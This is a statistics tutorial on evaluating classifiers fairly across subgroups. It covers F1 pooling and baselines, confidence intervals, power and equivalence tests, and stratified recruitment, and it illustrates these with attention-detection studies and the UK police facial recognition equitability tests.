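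| Fold | Positives | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 38% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| Pooled counts | 15 | 14 | 19 | 1 | 58% |

The average of the four F1 scores is 69%. For the same predictions, averaging precision and recall first and then calculating F1 from those averages gives 73%.

In another of their examples, the program flagged nothing in one fold. Pooling the counts from all the folds gave an F1 of 77%. Averaging the folds' F1 scores gave 67% if the researchers counted that fold as zero and 89% if they skipped it.

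Forman and Scholz compared ways of calculating F1 by simulating a million cross-validations of a classifier whose true F1 they knew. Only adding up the counts from all folds and calculating F1 once was almost free of bias, so they recommend that method. For AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives, they recommend averaging over folds instead. Models from different folds may use different scales, so ranking their outputs together can make good models look worse. In one case, AUC was 92% when averaged over folds and 80% when the outputs were merged.

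The same problem arises when researchers average F1 over people. Scoring each person and averaging the scores works well for accuracy, but the 15 people in the Colorado collection who never reported mind wandering would each have an F1 that is zero or undefined. To give everyone equal weight, an analyst can divide each person's counts by the number of recordings they supplied, add up the results, and calculate F1 from the totals.

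### What a program could score without watching the video

An F1 of 46% sounds poor, but without a baseline it is hard to say how poor. A program that flags a fraction q of recordings at random has a recall of q and a precision of π on average, so its F1 is about 2πq/(π + q). If it flags as often as the class really occurs, q equals π and F1 is simply π. The more it flags, the higher its F1, and if it flags everything,

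F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Bodonhelyi and colleagues compare their models with a "chance" F1. In four of the five collections, this figure equals the share of positives in the whole collection, including the training data. The German figure, 39.3%, matches the share in Bühler's description of the original data. The flag-everything column below is a new calculation from their published test-set counts. The model used here is the one without glasses features.

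| Test set | Positives | Positive share | Reported chance F1 | F1 if everything is flagged | Model's F1 | Model's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 100 of 302 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 49.8% | 45.9% | 37.7% |
| Korea | 36 of 241 | 14.9% | 16.9% | 26.0% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| Germany | 38 of 93 | 40.9% | 39.3% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 46.3% |
| EngageNet | 308 of 811 | 38.0% | 31.1% | 55.0% | 49.4% | 61.4% |
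| DAiSEE | 158 of 1,090 | 14.5% | 25.2% | 25.3% | 25.6% | 16.4% |

A program that flagged every recording would get a higher F1 than the model on four of the five test sets and come within 0.3 points of it on DAiSEE. So these F1 scores alone don't provide evidence that the models can detect anything.

They also don't show that the models learned nothing. A model that flags sparingly can have a lower F1 than a program that flags everything and still be far more useful, since a student who gets an alert every ten seconds will turn the alerts off. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is a better check here because random flags are right as often as the class occurs. On EngageNet, the model's precision was 61.4%, well above the 38.0% expected from random flagging. On Colorado, it was less than five points above the level expected from random flagging. For the same type of model, the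 researchers report an AUC of 70.0% on EngageNet and 50.8% on Colorado, where 50% is no better than guessing.

Federated models did somewhat better against this baseline. The best of the six algorithms beat it by 11 points on the Korean test set and by 7 on EngageNet. The gain was only about a point on Colorado and DAiSEE, and on the German data the best algorithm scored below the baseline. Choosing the best of six by their test scores also inflates the result.

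Each subgroup needs its own F1 baseline, because the share of positive examples may differ between subgroups. Adding glasses features raised F1 from 5.6% to 21.6% for the four people without glasses in DAiSEE. If those four supplied an average number of recordings, labelling every recording positive would have given an F1 of about 26% for them.

### Intervals for F1

F1 is not a simple proportion, so the Wilson formula can't be applied to it directly, but it can be calculated from a proportion. Let J be TP / (TP + FP + FN), the fraction of positive or flagged recordings that the model flags correctly. Then F1 = 2J/(1 + J). *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (Lam, Gopal and Qian, 2023) proposes calculating a Wilson interval for J and converting its two limits to F1 with this formula.

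For the model in the first section, with 24 true positives, 16 false alarms and 6 misses, J is 24/46 and F1 is 68.6%. The interval for J runs from 38% to 66%, which gives 55% to 79% for F1. With 3 true positives, 2 false alarms and 1 miss, F1 is almost the same, 66.7%, but its interval runs from 32% to 90%. Adding hundreds of correctly unflagged recordings would not narrow this interval, because J doesn't include them.

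The Bayesian approach comes from Goutte and Gaussier (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Precision, Recall and F-Score, with Implication for Evaluation*. They describe precision by the distribution Beta(TP + λ, FP + λ) and recall by Beta(TP + λ, FN + λ), where λ sets the prior and is usually 1 or ½. For F1, the model amounts to drawing J from

Beta(TP + λ, FP + FN + 2λ)

and converting each draw as before. With the same 3, 2 and 1 and a λ of 1, the middle 95% of the draws runs from 27% to 86%. Free software from the Idiap Research Institute (2023) simulates this distribution and can also estimate the probability that one F1 is higher than another.

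Both methods assume that recordings are independent, so they understate the uncertainty when each wearer supplies many. Resampling whole wearers instead of single recordings accounts for this, with F1 calculated from the pooled counts of the wearers drawn. But with only two wearers, as in the German test set, the interval runs from one wearer's F1 to the other's.

Some draws may also contain no positives. Anglin left these draws out in simulations. For F1, Anglin proposed adding one imaginary recording to each cell of the table (true positive, false alarm, miss and correct non-flag) before resampling.

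### Recall, specificity and AUC

Recall depends only on the positive recordings and specificity only on the negative ones, so changing the positive share leaves both the same, as long as the recordings within each class are equally hard. The same is true of AUC. A study of chest X-rays shows how these measures can reveal differences that F1 would hide. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (October 2026), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested a model that looks for enlarged hearts on 22,281 images. They used software to sort the images into 15 subgroups, in which the positive share ranged from 8% to 61%.

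In one subgroup, the model had a recall of 98% and a specificity of 2%, so it flagged nearly everyone. Its AUC there was 67%, the lowest of all, against 86% for the full dataset. The researchers don't report F1, but their other figures put it at about 76% in this subgroup and 52% overall, because 61% of the subgroup's images were positive. Anyone who compared F1 would have thought the model worked best in this subgroup.

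Recall and specificity need to appear together. For Black patients in the same study, recall was 60%, compared with 47% for everyone, but specificity was 89%, compared with 94%. AUC was 86% for both. The model seems to have ranked Black patients' images about as well as other people's but flagged them more readily. AUC alone would not have shown this, because it doesn't depend on the threshold the developers set for flagging.

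A model can also achieve higher recall in a small subgroup by flagging more items overall. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) therefore compares recall in the neglected subgroups with recall in the others, and also reports F1 to show any loss of precision.

Recall and specificity are still uncertain when the counts are small. The Colorado wearers had only 11 positive recordings, of which the model found about eight. Even if those recordings were independent, the Wilson interval for recall would run from 43% to 90%. Specificity can also be undefined, as it is for each of the eight people in that collection who supplied only positive recordings. A reader needs to know how many positives each recall is based on, how many negatives each specificity is based on, and how many people supplied the recordings for each.

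Averaging F1 over both classes does not solve the problem. In their appendix, Bodonhelyi and colleagues recommend *weighted F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by how common the class is. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) finds that weighted F1 depends heavily on the class shares, does not correct for chance, and offers no clear advantage over accuracy. The Korean test set for federated models had 15 positives among 241 recordings, so a program that never flagged anyone would have a weighted F1 of 90.8%, compared with 78.6% for the best federated model.

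*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for using balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, when testing language models that judge other models' answers. This score doesn't change with the share of positives, and it is 50% for any program that flags everything, nothing or a random selection.

### When F1 is still useful

Recall and specificity alone don't show how often an alert will be right. If both are 80%, about 69% of alerts are false for students whose minds wander in 10% of recordings. Those students would find the system worse than students who are distracted half the time, even though its recall and specificity are the same for both groups. The gap in precision, and therefore in F1, reflects a real difference in how useful the alerts are, provided that each group's share of positives in the test matches its share in actual use.

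F1 is also useful when negatives are plentiful and easy to classify. Baygin and colleagues give the example of a model with 90 true positives, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its accuracy is 83% with 10 true negatives and 99.8% with 10,000, but its F1 is 90% in both cases.

F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which may not suit the people using the system. In another example from Baygin and colleagues, a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold with the highest F1 is the most expensive of the five they compare. For a student trying to concentrate, a false alarm may well be worse than a miss. Reporting precision and recall separately lets readers decide how much each error matters.

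Researchers can make F1 comparable between subgroups by recalculating it from each subgroup's recall and false positive rate, using the same share of positives for every subgroup. In Colorado, if the three glasses wearers did supply 70 recordings, a common share of 33% would shrink the F1 gap from 28.5 points to about 6. The false positive rates would still be 75% for wearers and 36% for the others, a difference that might be due to glasses or just to those three people.

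## When can a test show that a system works equally well for two subgroups?

Suppose a model gives the right answer for 18 of 20 people without glasses and 16 of 20 with them. To judge whether chance could explain the 10-point gap, researchers usually calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model were equally accurate for both groups. Here it is 0.66. By convention, a difference is statistically significant only if p is below 0.05, so they would report no significant difference.

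That doesn't show that the model works equally well for both groups. A 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 13 points better for wearers to 33 points worse. According to a paper described in Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’*, about half of research papers and conference presentations mistake a non-significant result for proof of equality. Pickering, Pilbrow and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing significant inequity*, warn that small subgroups increase the risk both of finding a difference that isn't there and of concluding that there is none when there is.

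In a very small test set, even the worst possible result may not be significant. The Korean test set in the attention study had one wearer and two other students. If each had supplied one recording, and the model had been wrong about the wearer and right about the others, the p-value would have been 1/3. With EngageNet's four wearers and twelve others, if a model were right about all twelve, p would fall below 0.05 only if the model were wrong about at least three of the four wearers.

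### Power and the minimum detectable difference

The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. To calculate it, start with the standard error of the gap between two groups of n people each:

s = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n),

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. The test finds a significant difference when the measured gap is larger than about 1.96s. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84s beyond that limit, so it must be about 2.8s. Solving for n gives

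n = 2.8² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 90% and 80% at the two-sided 5% significance level, researchers need 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 people in each group. With 20 in each group, the power is only about 14%, so they would miss a real 10-point gap about six times out of seven.

The formula also works in the other direction. The *minimum detectable difference* is the smallest true gap that a test would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. This table assumes that the model is right 90% of the time for the better-served group:

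| People in each group | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51 points |
| 20 | 36 points |
| 50 | 22 points |
| 100 | 15 points |
| 200 | 10 points |
| 500 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points |

The figures for 10 and 20 people are rough, because the normal approximation is poor in such small groups. The table also assumes one recording per person. Even with 20 wearers and 2,000 others, the minimum detectable difference is 31 points.

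### Testing for equivalence

To show that two groups' accuracies are close, researchers can use *equivalence testing*. Before they see the results, they set the gap they will tolerate, say 5 points. They then test two possibilities, that the model is at least 5 points less accurate for the first group than for the second and that it is at least 5 points more accurate. If they can reject both at the 5% level, they can call the accuracies equivalent within 5 points. In practice, they check whether a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.

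An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so the developer has to show that any difference between the subgroups falls within a tolerated range. With a small sample, the interval for the difference is too wide to fit inside that range, which gives the developer a reason to recruit more people. In an ordinary test, a small sample instead makes it easy to report no difference.

Showing equivalence also takes a lot of people. If a model is right exactly 90% of the time for both groups, a test needs about 155 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap in accuracy is below 10 points, about 620 for 5 points and nearly 3,900 for 2 points. If the model is really 5 points less accurate for one group, the test needs about 540 people per group to have the same chance of showing that the gap is below 10 points.

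A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to tolerate. With 10,000 people per group and measured accuracies of 90% and 89%, the gap is significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the gap runs only from 0.3 to 1.7 points.

Choosing how large a gap to tolerate requires a judgment about consequences, so it can't be done by statistics alone. A five-point gap may be acceptable in a program that suggests when a student should take a break, but not in one that sends police officers to stop people. Testers have to set the tolerance before they see the interval, because otherwise they can choose one that just contains it.

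### Live face recognition and the enlarged watchlist

The Metropolitan Police in London (the Met) uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a *watchlist* of photographs of wanted people. When the similarity between a passer-by's face and a photograph is above a set threshold, the system alerts officers. With a higher threshold, the system gives fewer false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

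*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports a test of NeoFace, the NEC system used by the Metropolitan Police. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the test with 405 volunteers recruited from agencies for film extras and from the police cadets. The volunteers joined the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Most walked past the cameras about ten times, making about 4,000 passes in total. At the default threshold of 0.60, the system recognized people on the watchlist in 89% of passes.

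False alerts were harder to measure because they are rare. With a watchlist of 10,000 faces, the estimated rate was one in 6,000 passes, so the laboratory would probably have seen none in 4,000 passes. It therefore used a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. If each comparison has a very small probability e of producing a false match, a pass compared with N faces has a probability of about N × e of producing a false alert. A list 17.8 times as long should therefore produce about 17.8 times as many false alerts, and dividing by 17.8 gives an estimate for the shorter list.

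This makes rare errors visible without recruiting more people. But it relies on the watchlists having a similar make-up, and Mansfield notes that police watchlists don't have this even balance. It also adds no new volunteers. If one volunteer closely resembles one person on the long list, that volunteer may set off an alert on pass after pass. A list a tenth as long would probably not include the lookalike, and those alerts would stop. If it did include the lookalike, they would be as frequent as before. The average rate falls tenfold, which doesn't match the change in the volunteer's own rate in either case.

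Mansfield counted the system as equitable if any one of three conditions held: performance did not vary between groups, the variation was not statistically significant, or it made virtually no difference in practice. A system can meet the second condition merely because the test had too few volunteers to provide evidence of a difference, and with five volunteers in each group, almost any system would have passed.

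These are the numbers of people who had at least one false alert:

| Threshold | Asian volunteers (98) | Black volunteers (111) | White volunteers (170) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the imbalance was significant (p < 0.01). At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no significant imbalance and rated the system equitable. In 2023, Mansfield told a parliamentary committee that the system showed a bias against Black people at low thresholds but that, as far as Mansfield knew, the police did not use those thresholds (Biometric Update, *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*).

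### Seven people with false alerts

In August 2025, as the Met prepared to use the cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, objected that the force's "decisive conclusions" about the absence of bias rested on "just seven false matches", according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. There were actually twelve false alerts at 0.60, but they came from seven people, and the number of people matters more for comparing groups.

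The laboratory tested for false matches at 0.64, the threshold the Met uses, and found none, although Fussey also said that it had not assessed them there. Even with no false alerts among 111 Black volunteers, the exact interval for the share of Black people who would have one in about ten passes runs up to 3.3%. For a watchlist of 10,000, the same scaling lowers that limit to about 0.2%. This is reassuring about how often false alerts happen, but it is little help in judging whether they happen equally often to everyone.

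The Met publicly defended the technology as "reliable and effective" and said that only one in more than 33,000 potential matches in 2024 had proved inaccurate. This doesn't answer Fussey, since a low overall error rate is compatible with a large relative difference between groups.

Fussey is right that seven people can't establish equality, but they can provide some evidence of inequality. None of the seven was White, although White volunteers were 45% of those in the table. Mansfield gives no p-value for this threshold, but a new exact test on Mansfield's counts of people affected in each ethnic group gives p = 0.017. The result is only suggestive, because it is one of several comparisons that someone could make after seeing the data. The age figures are harder to attribute to chance. All seven were between 21 and 30, an age group that accounted for 26% of the passes. If age made no difference,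 all seven would fall into a single age group, whichever of the four it was, in about one in 4,000 tests.

The Met's records show that its cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and falsely flagged ten people, eight of them Black, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Officers stopped six of the ten and arrested none. The Met said the demographic imbalance was not statistically significant.

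Whether the imbalance is statistically significant depends on who walked past the cameras. The exact 95% interval for eight out of ten false alerts runs from 44% to 97.5%, so the imbalance is significant unless at least 44% of the people scanned were Black. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners were Black. The share may be much higher where the Met deploys its cameras, but it would have to be more than three times as high for the imbalance not to be significant. Even a significant imbalance would not prove that the software is at fault, because a watchlist with many Black faces would also produce more false alerts for Black passers-by.

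The courts have not settled the matter. In April 2026 the High Court ruled that the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition was lawful, but it described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

### The same volunteers, another system

The laboratory later reused the recordings, now with 401 volunteers, to test a system from Corsight against a watchlist of 180,000 faces. It published the results in March 2026 as *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*. Corsight's thresholds are on a different scale from NEC's, and some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. At that setting, the system produced seven false alerts, from three people.

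The table lists the share of people who had any false alert separately from the rate of false alerts per pass. The intervals are new calculations and apply to the share of people.

| Group | People | With a false alert | Exact 95% interval | False alerts | Rate per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 0 | 0% to 6.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Asian men | 45 | 1 | 0.1% to 11.8% | 1 | 0.22% |
| Black women | 60 | 1 | 0.04% to 8.9% | 5 | 0.83% |
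| Black men | 51 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.4% | 1 | 0.20% |
| White women | 82 | 0 | 0% to 4.4% | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 86 | 0 | 0% to 4.2% | 0 | 0% |

The laboratory doesn't list false alerts by person, but we can work them out from its averages. The 60 Black women each made about ten passes, so a rate of 0.83% means five false alerts. Only one of these women had any, so she accounts for five of the seven false alerts.

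Counting passes as if they were independent would give a misleading answer. Black women had false alerts on 5 of about 600 passes and White volunteers on none of about 1,680, a difference with a p-value of about 0.001. But all 5 came from one woman, and comparing the number of people who had false alerts (1 of 60 against 0 of 168) gives a p-value of 0.26. The laboratory avoided this mistake by calculating a rate for each person and then comparing the averages.

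Its method has a different weakness when so few people are affected. If only one person in a group has false alerts, the group's average rate equals its standard error, whether that person had one alert or ten. For Black women, both were 0.83%. When such a group is compared with one that had no false alerts, the difference divided by its standard error is therefore 1, and significance requires about 2. To reach that, at least four of the 60 women would have to have had false alerts, in similar numbers. For an 80% chance of seeing at least four, the true share of Black women affected would have to be about 9%.

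The laboratory acknowledged that there were too few false alerts at the threshold of 55 to reveal a difference between groups. It still rated the system equitable at that threshold because its criteria require only that any statistically significant difference be inconsequential, so a difference that the test can't detect doesn't count against the system.

The results at lower thresholds suggest that the gap is real. At 45, the rate per pass was 5.0% for Black women, 0.2% for White men and zero for White women, and the variation between groups was significant. Between 45 and 55, the rate fell about sevenfold overall and sixfold for Black women. Nothing in these figures suggests that the disparity goes away at the higher threshold, but too few errors remain there to measure it.

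A better argument for the system is that its errors are rare enough not to matter. The laboratory could judge this against College of Policing guidance, which suggests that false alerts should occur on fewer than one in 1,000 passes. With a watchlist of 1,800, the estimated rate for Black women at threshold 55 is about one in 12,000. Even if the true share of Black women affected were 8.9%, the top of the interval, and each of those affected set off an alert on every pass, the rate with this watchlist would be 0.089%, just within the standard. This assumes, as the laboratory does, that rates shrink in proportion to the watchlist.

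The case is much weaker with a watchlist of 18,000. The estimate for Black women is about one in 1,200, which is close to the limit, and the same pessimistic calculation gives nearly nine in 1,000. Two more alerts from the same woman would have put the estimate above the limit, but the system would have kept its rating because the difference would still not have been significant.

### When 60 people are enough

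The same volunteers were enough to reveal a large gap in a third system. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers software from Cognitec, which British police use to search photographs in the Police National Database. Officers submit a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces on file.

The laboratory ran 3,914 searches with photographs of volunteers who had no pictures on file, so every match was false. At a threshold of 0.80, 9.9% of searches for Black women returned a false match, compared with 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for White volunteers. The standard error for Black women was 2.6 percentage points, so the gap between them and Black men was more than three and a half times its standard error.

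At 0.85, the rate for Black women was 1.2%, and no other combination of ethnicity and gender was above 0.4%. The laboratory considered this variation too small to be significant. At 0.90 there were no false matches. Someone who saw only the results for 0.85 might have reported finding no bias.

The finding at 0.80 led the Home Office to admit in December 2025 that the technology was biased. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the bias had been known for more than a year, and police forces had argued successfully against a measure to address it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog for police use of such technology.

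None of the three tests compared people with and without glasses. Volunteers could choose whether to wear glasses or sunglasses on the street, and the laboratory doesn't say how many wore glasses. Glasses may matter. When Mansfield tested NeoFace on photographs taken with a police phone, five correct matches had unusually low similarity scores, and in four of them reflections in the person's glasses hid parts of the face or eyes. The software still ranked the right person first each time. The laboratory photographed volunteers who normally wear glasses both with and without them, so it could compare the same faces in both conditions without recruiting more volunteers.

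### When the worst subgroup is only unlucky

Testing many subgroups also raises the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. If a system works equally well for everyone, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a difference has to reach p < 0.005. This keeps the overall risk of a false finding at or below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. Telling 90% from 80% accuracy would then take about 333 people per group instead of 200.

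The National Physical Laboratory did not correct for multiple tests, explaining that a correction increases the chance of missing real differences. Because its criteria count a non-significant result as a pass, a correction would also have made it easier for a system to be rated equitable. This problem doesn't arise when an equivalence test has to succeed for every subgroup, because the risk of wrongly declaring all of them equivalent stays at 5% without a correction.

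One result from the 2023 test could be mistaken for proof of either equality or a real difference. NeoFace recognized Black women on the watchlist in 83% of passes and everyone else in 90%. The p-value was 0.051, so Mansfield classed the difference as not significant and the system as equitable. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about zero to 14 percentage points, so the result is very weak evidence of equality. But Black women were the lowest-scoring of six groups, and if the system worked equally well for all six, at least one would have a p-value this low by chance in roughly a quarter of such tests.

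The result can also depend on the choice of test. In the Corsight test, the system recognized Black men most often, in 94.3% of passes, and White men least often, in 86.5%. A single test across all six groups gave p = 0.15. Comparing only these two groups gives a p-value of about 0.002, which stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by 15 to account for the 15 possible pairs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of ethnicity, because more Black volunteers attended on the day when the system recognized people best.

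The worst subgroup score can be misleading even without a significance test. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for each of ten subgroups, and each subgroup has 20 people. The lowest of the ten scores will be 79% on average, and it will be 80% or less in about three tests out of four. The highest will average close to 99%, so the gap between the best and worst subgroups will typically be about 20 points even though the model is equally accurate for all of them. With 200 people in each subgroup, the lowest score would average about 87%.

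*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups, are too high on average for this reason. The excess is greatest for attributes with many small categories. A model can therefore seem to discriminate more by ethnicity than by gender just because the test had more ethnic groups and fewer people in each. The paper proposes measuring the variance of the scores across groups and subtracting the variance expected from sampling alone. In the example, chance alone gives the ten scores a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, so only variation beyond that would suggest a real difference.

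The correction applies to the summary across all groups and doesn't show which low score reflects a real difference. The most direct way to find out is to test new people from the lowest-scoring subgroup. If its low score was due to chance, its score on the new people will average 90%, like everyone else's.

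## How should participants be recruited and split so that each subgroup can be judged?

Researchers use "stratified" for two procedures. In *stratified sampling*, they recruit a set number of people from each subgroup instead of leaving the numbers to chance. In a *stratified split*, they divide the people they already have so that the training and test sets contain each subgroup in similar proportions. If a collection has 12 glasses wearers, a stratified split can only divide those 12 between the two sets, and researchers can get more only by recruiting them.

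### When chance leaves a subgroup out

Suppose researchers draw three test participants at random from the 15 people in the Korean collection, seven of whom wear glasses. There are 455 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain only people without glasses, so the chance of testing no wearer is 56/455, or 12%. In general, if G of N people belong to a subgroup and researchers draw k people, the chance of missing the subgroup entirely is

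C(N − G, k) / C(N, k).

The table applies this to the five collections in the attention study. The last column shows how many wearers the test set would contain if it had the same share of them as the whole collection.

| Collection | Wearers | People tested | Chance of no wearer | Wearers at a proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | 7 of 15 | 3 | 12% | 1.4 |
| Colorado | 12 of 130 | 13 | 27% | 1.2 |
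| Germany | 24 of 77 | 8 | 4% | 2.5 |
| EngageNet | 33 of 99 | 16 | under 0.1% | 5.3 |
| DAiSEE | 54 of 112 | 12 | under 0.1% | 5.8 |

In Colorado, a random draw would include at most one wearer about two times in three.

The Korean test set that Bodonhelyi and colleagues used for their federated models included no students who wore glasses. To compare students with and without glasses, they adjusted the draw by hand. This added one wearer but also raised the number of positive recordings from 15 to 36, and that increase alone could change F1. In Colorado, their changes reduced the number of wearers tested from four to three. A rule set in advance would have been better, because it would have removed any doubt about whether the results had influenced the choice.

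### Splitting by person and by subgroup

To make a stratified, person-wise split, researchers start from a list of people rather than recordings. They divide the list into glasses wearers and others, shuffle each group, and move the same fraction of each into the test set. Standard software usually stratifies by the label the model predicts, such as mind wandering, and doesn't stratify by glasses unless the researchers specify it.

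With a tenth of the people held out for testing, this puts one wearer and 12 others in Colorado's test set. It removes the 27% chance of having no wearer, but also the 34% chance of having two or more. The researchers could put six of the 12 wearers in the test set, but that would leave only six for training.

Stratifying by glasses is harder in federated learning because the server never receives the videos, which would show who wears them. Bodonhelyi and colleagues could have stratified because they only simulated federated learning, with all the data on one server. In real use, each student's computer would have to report whether the student wears glasses.

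### Testing every wearer once

Cross-validation makes better use of the wearers in a collection, provided that researchers divide the collection by person, for example into ten folds with similar shares of wearers. Each person is then tested exactly once, by a model trained without their data. Across the five collections, this would raise the number of wearers tested from 18 to 130 without new recruitment.

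Repeating a random split ten times is less efficient. If each split tests a tenth of the people, a given wearer has a 35% chance of never being tested, while others are tested several times.

In leave-one-person-out testing, each fold is one person. Each model can then train on almost all the data, but Colorado would need 130 models instead of ten. Tuning the models adds more training runs. Bodonhelyi and colleagues used cross-validation only for tuning, and trying ten learning rates on five folds took 50 training runs. To keep test participants from influencing the settings, they would have to repeat this search for each of the ten test folds, which takes 500 runs.

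Results from different folds are not fully independent. With ten folds, any two models share eight ninths of their training participants, so one unusual person can affect nearly all the models. An interval that treats the folds as ten separate experiments can therefore be too narrow. The score also measures the training method, averaged over ten models, rather than the single model a developer will release.

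Twelve wearers is still a small sample. If each supplied one recording and the models got ten right, the Wilson interval for accuracy would run from 55% to 95%.

### How many wearers to recruit

Researchers can decide how precise a subgroup's score needs to be and work backwards. For an expected accuracy p, setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin of error d and solving for the number of people gives

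n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

For an expected accuracy of 90% and a margin of 5 points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 138 wearers. A margin of 10 points requires 35 wearers, and a margin of 2 points requires 864.

Recruiting enough glasses wearers can require a very large study if researchers recruit without regard to glasses. Belopolsky and Perdreau recruited through Prolific, an online pool of volunteers, and 42 of their 505 participants (8.3%) wore glasses. At that rate, recruiting about 1,660 people would give them only a roughly even chance of getting at least 138 wearers. For a 90% chance, they would need about 1,840.

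With a short screening question, they could instead invite 138 wearers and 138 others. They would still have to screen about 1,660 people but would test only 276. At about 14 minutes per session, this would cut total testing time from 387 hours to 64.

The formula assumes one recording per person. If each wearer supplied 20 recordings with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 46 wearers after accounting for the design effect, and adding more recordings per wearer would not reduce that number below 41. Only positive recordings count toward recall, so with one recording per person and 30% of recordings positive, researchers would need about 460 wearers to get 138 positives.

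The expected accuracy is also a guess. If the model turns out to be right only 80% of the time, 138 wearers give a margin of 6.7 points instead of 5. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. Researchers can then choose a sample size that has, say, a 90% chance of giving the precision they want, and can set this requirement separately for minority subgroups.

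### Dividing a fixed number of places

Researchers who can afford 500 participants have to decide how many of them should wear glasses. *Proportional allocation* matches each subgroup's share of participants to its share of users, and *equal allocation* gives every subgroup the same number of places. *Neyman allocation*, described by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, gives more places to subgroups whose results vary more.

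The best way to split participants depends on what the study is for. The variance of the difference between two groups' average results is σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, where σ is the standard deviation of individual results in each group and n is the group's size. If the groups vary equally, 77 people in each group (154 in total) would allow about as precise a comparison as Belopolsky and Perdreau's 42 wearers and 463 others (505 in total).

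If scores vary more in one group than in another, *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends dividing the places in proportion to each group's standard deviation, σ. To estimate the overall score across users, the places should instead be in proportion to σ multiplied by the group's share of users. Both rules are called Neyman allocation, but they can give very different numbers of participants per group.

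In this example, 10% of users wear glasses, and the model is right for 80% of wearers and 90% of others. The last three columns are standard errors in percentage points.

| Allocation of 500 people | Wearers | Others | Wearers' accuracy | Gap between groups | Accuracy for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 450 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 1.39 |
| Neyman, for all users | 65 | 435 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 1.39 |
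| Equal | 250 | 250 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.73 |
| Neyman, for the gap | 286 | 214 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.86 |

Equal allocation does almost as well as Neyman allocation for comparing the groups and doesn't require the researchers to guess σ, so it is a sensible default unless one group is much harder to recruit. If each wearer costs four times as much to recruit as anyone else, recruiting one wearer for every two others gives the best comparison for the money.

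With equal groups, the plain average over all participants no longer describes the users, because half the participants wear glasses and only a tenth of the users do. Researchers can correct this by *reweighting* each subgroup's accuracy by its share of the users. If W is that share, the standard error is

√(sum over subgroups of W² × σ² / n).

Reweighting loses some precision. In the table, the overall accuracy from 250 wearers and 250 others is only as precise as it would be with about 326 people recruited in proportion. That loss seems small compared with the benefit of halving the uncertainty about wearers.

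Reweighting loses much more precision when a small subgroup has to represent a large one. Suppose researchers tested all 130 people in the Colorado collection and reweighted the 12 wearers to 48% of the total, the European figure. If scores vary equally within both groups, the result would be only as precise as one from about 47 people. Reweighting is impossible if a test set has no wearers.

### Letting early results guide recruitment

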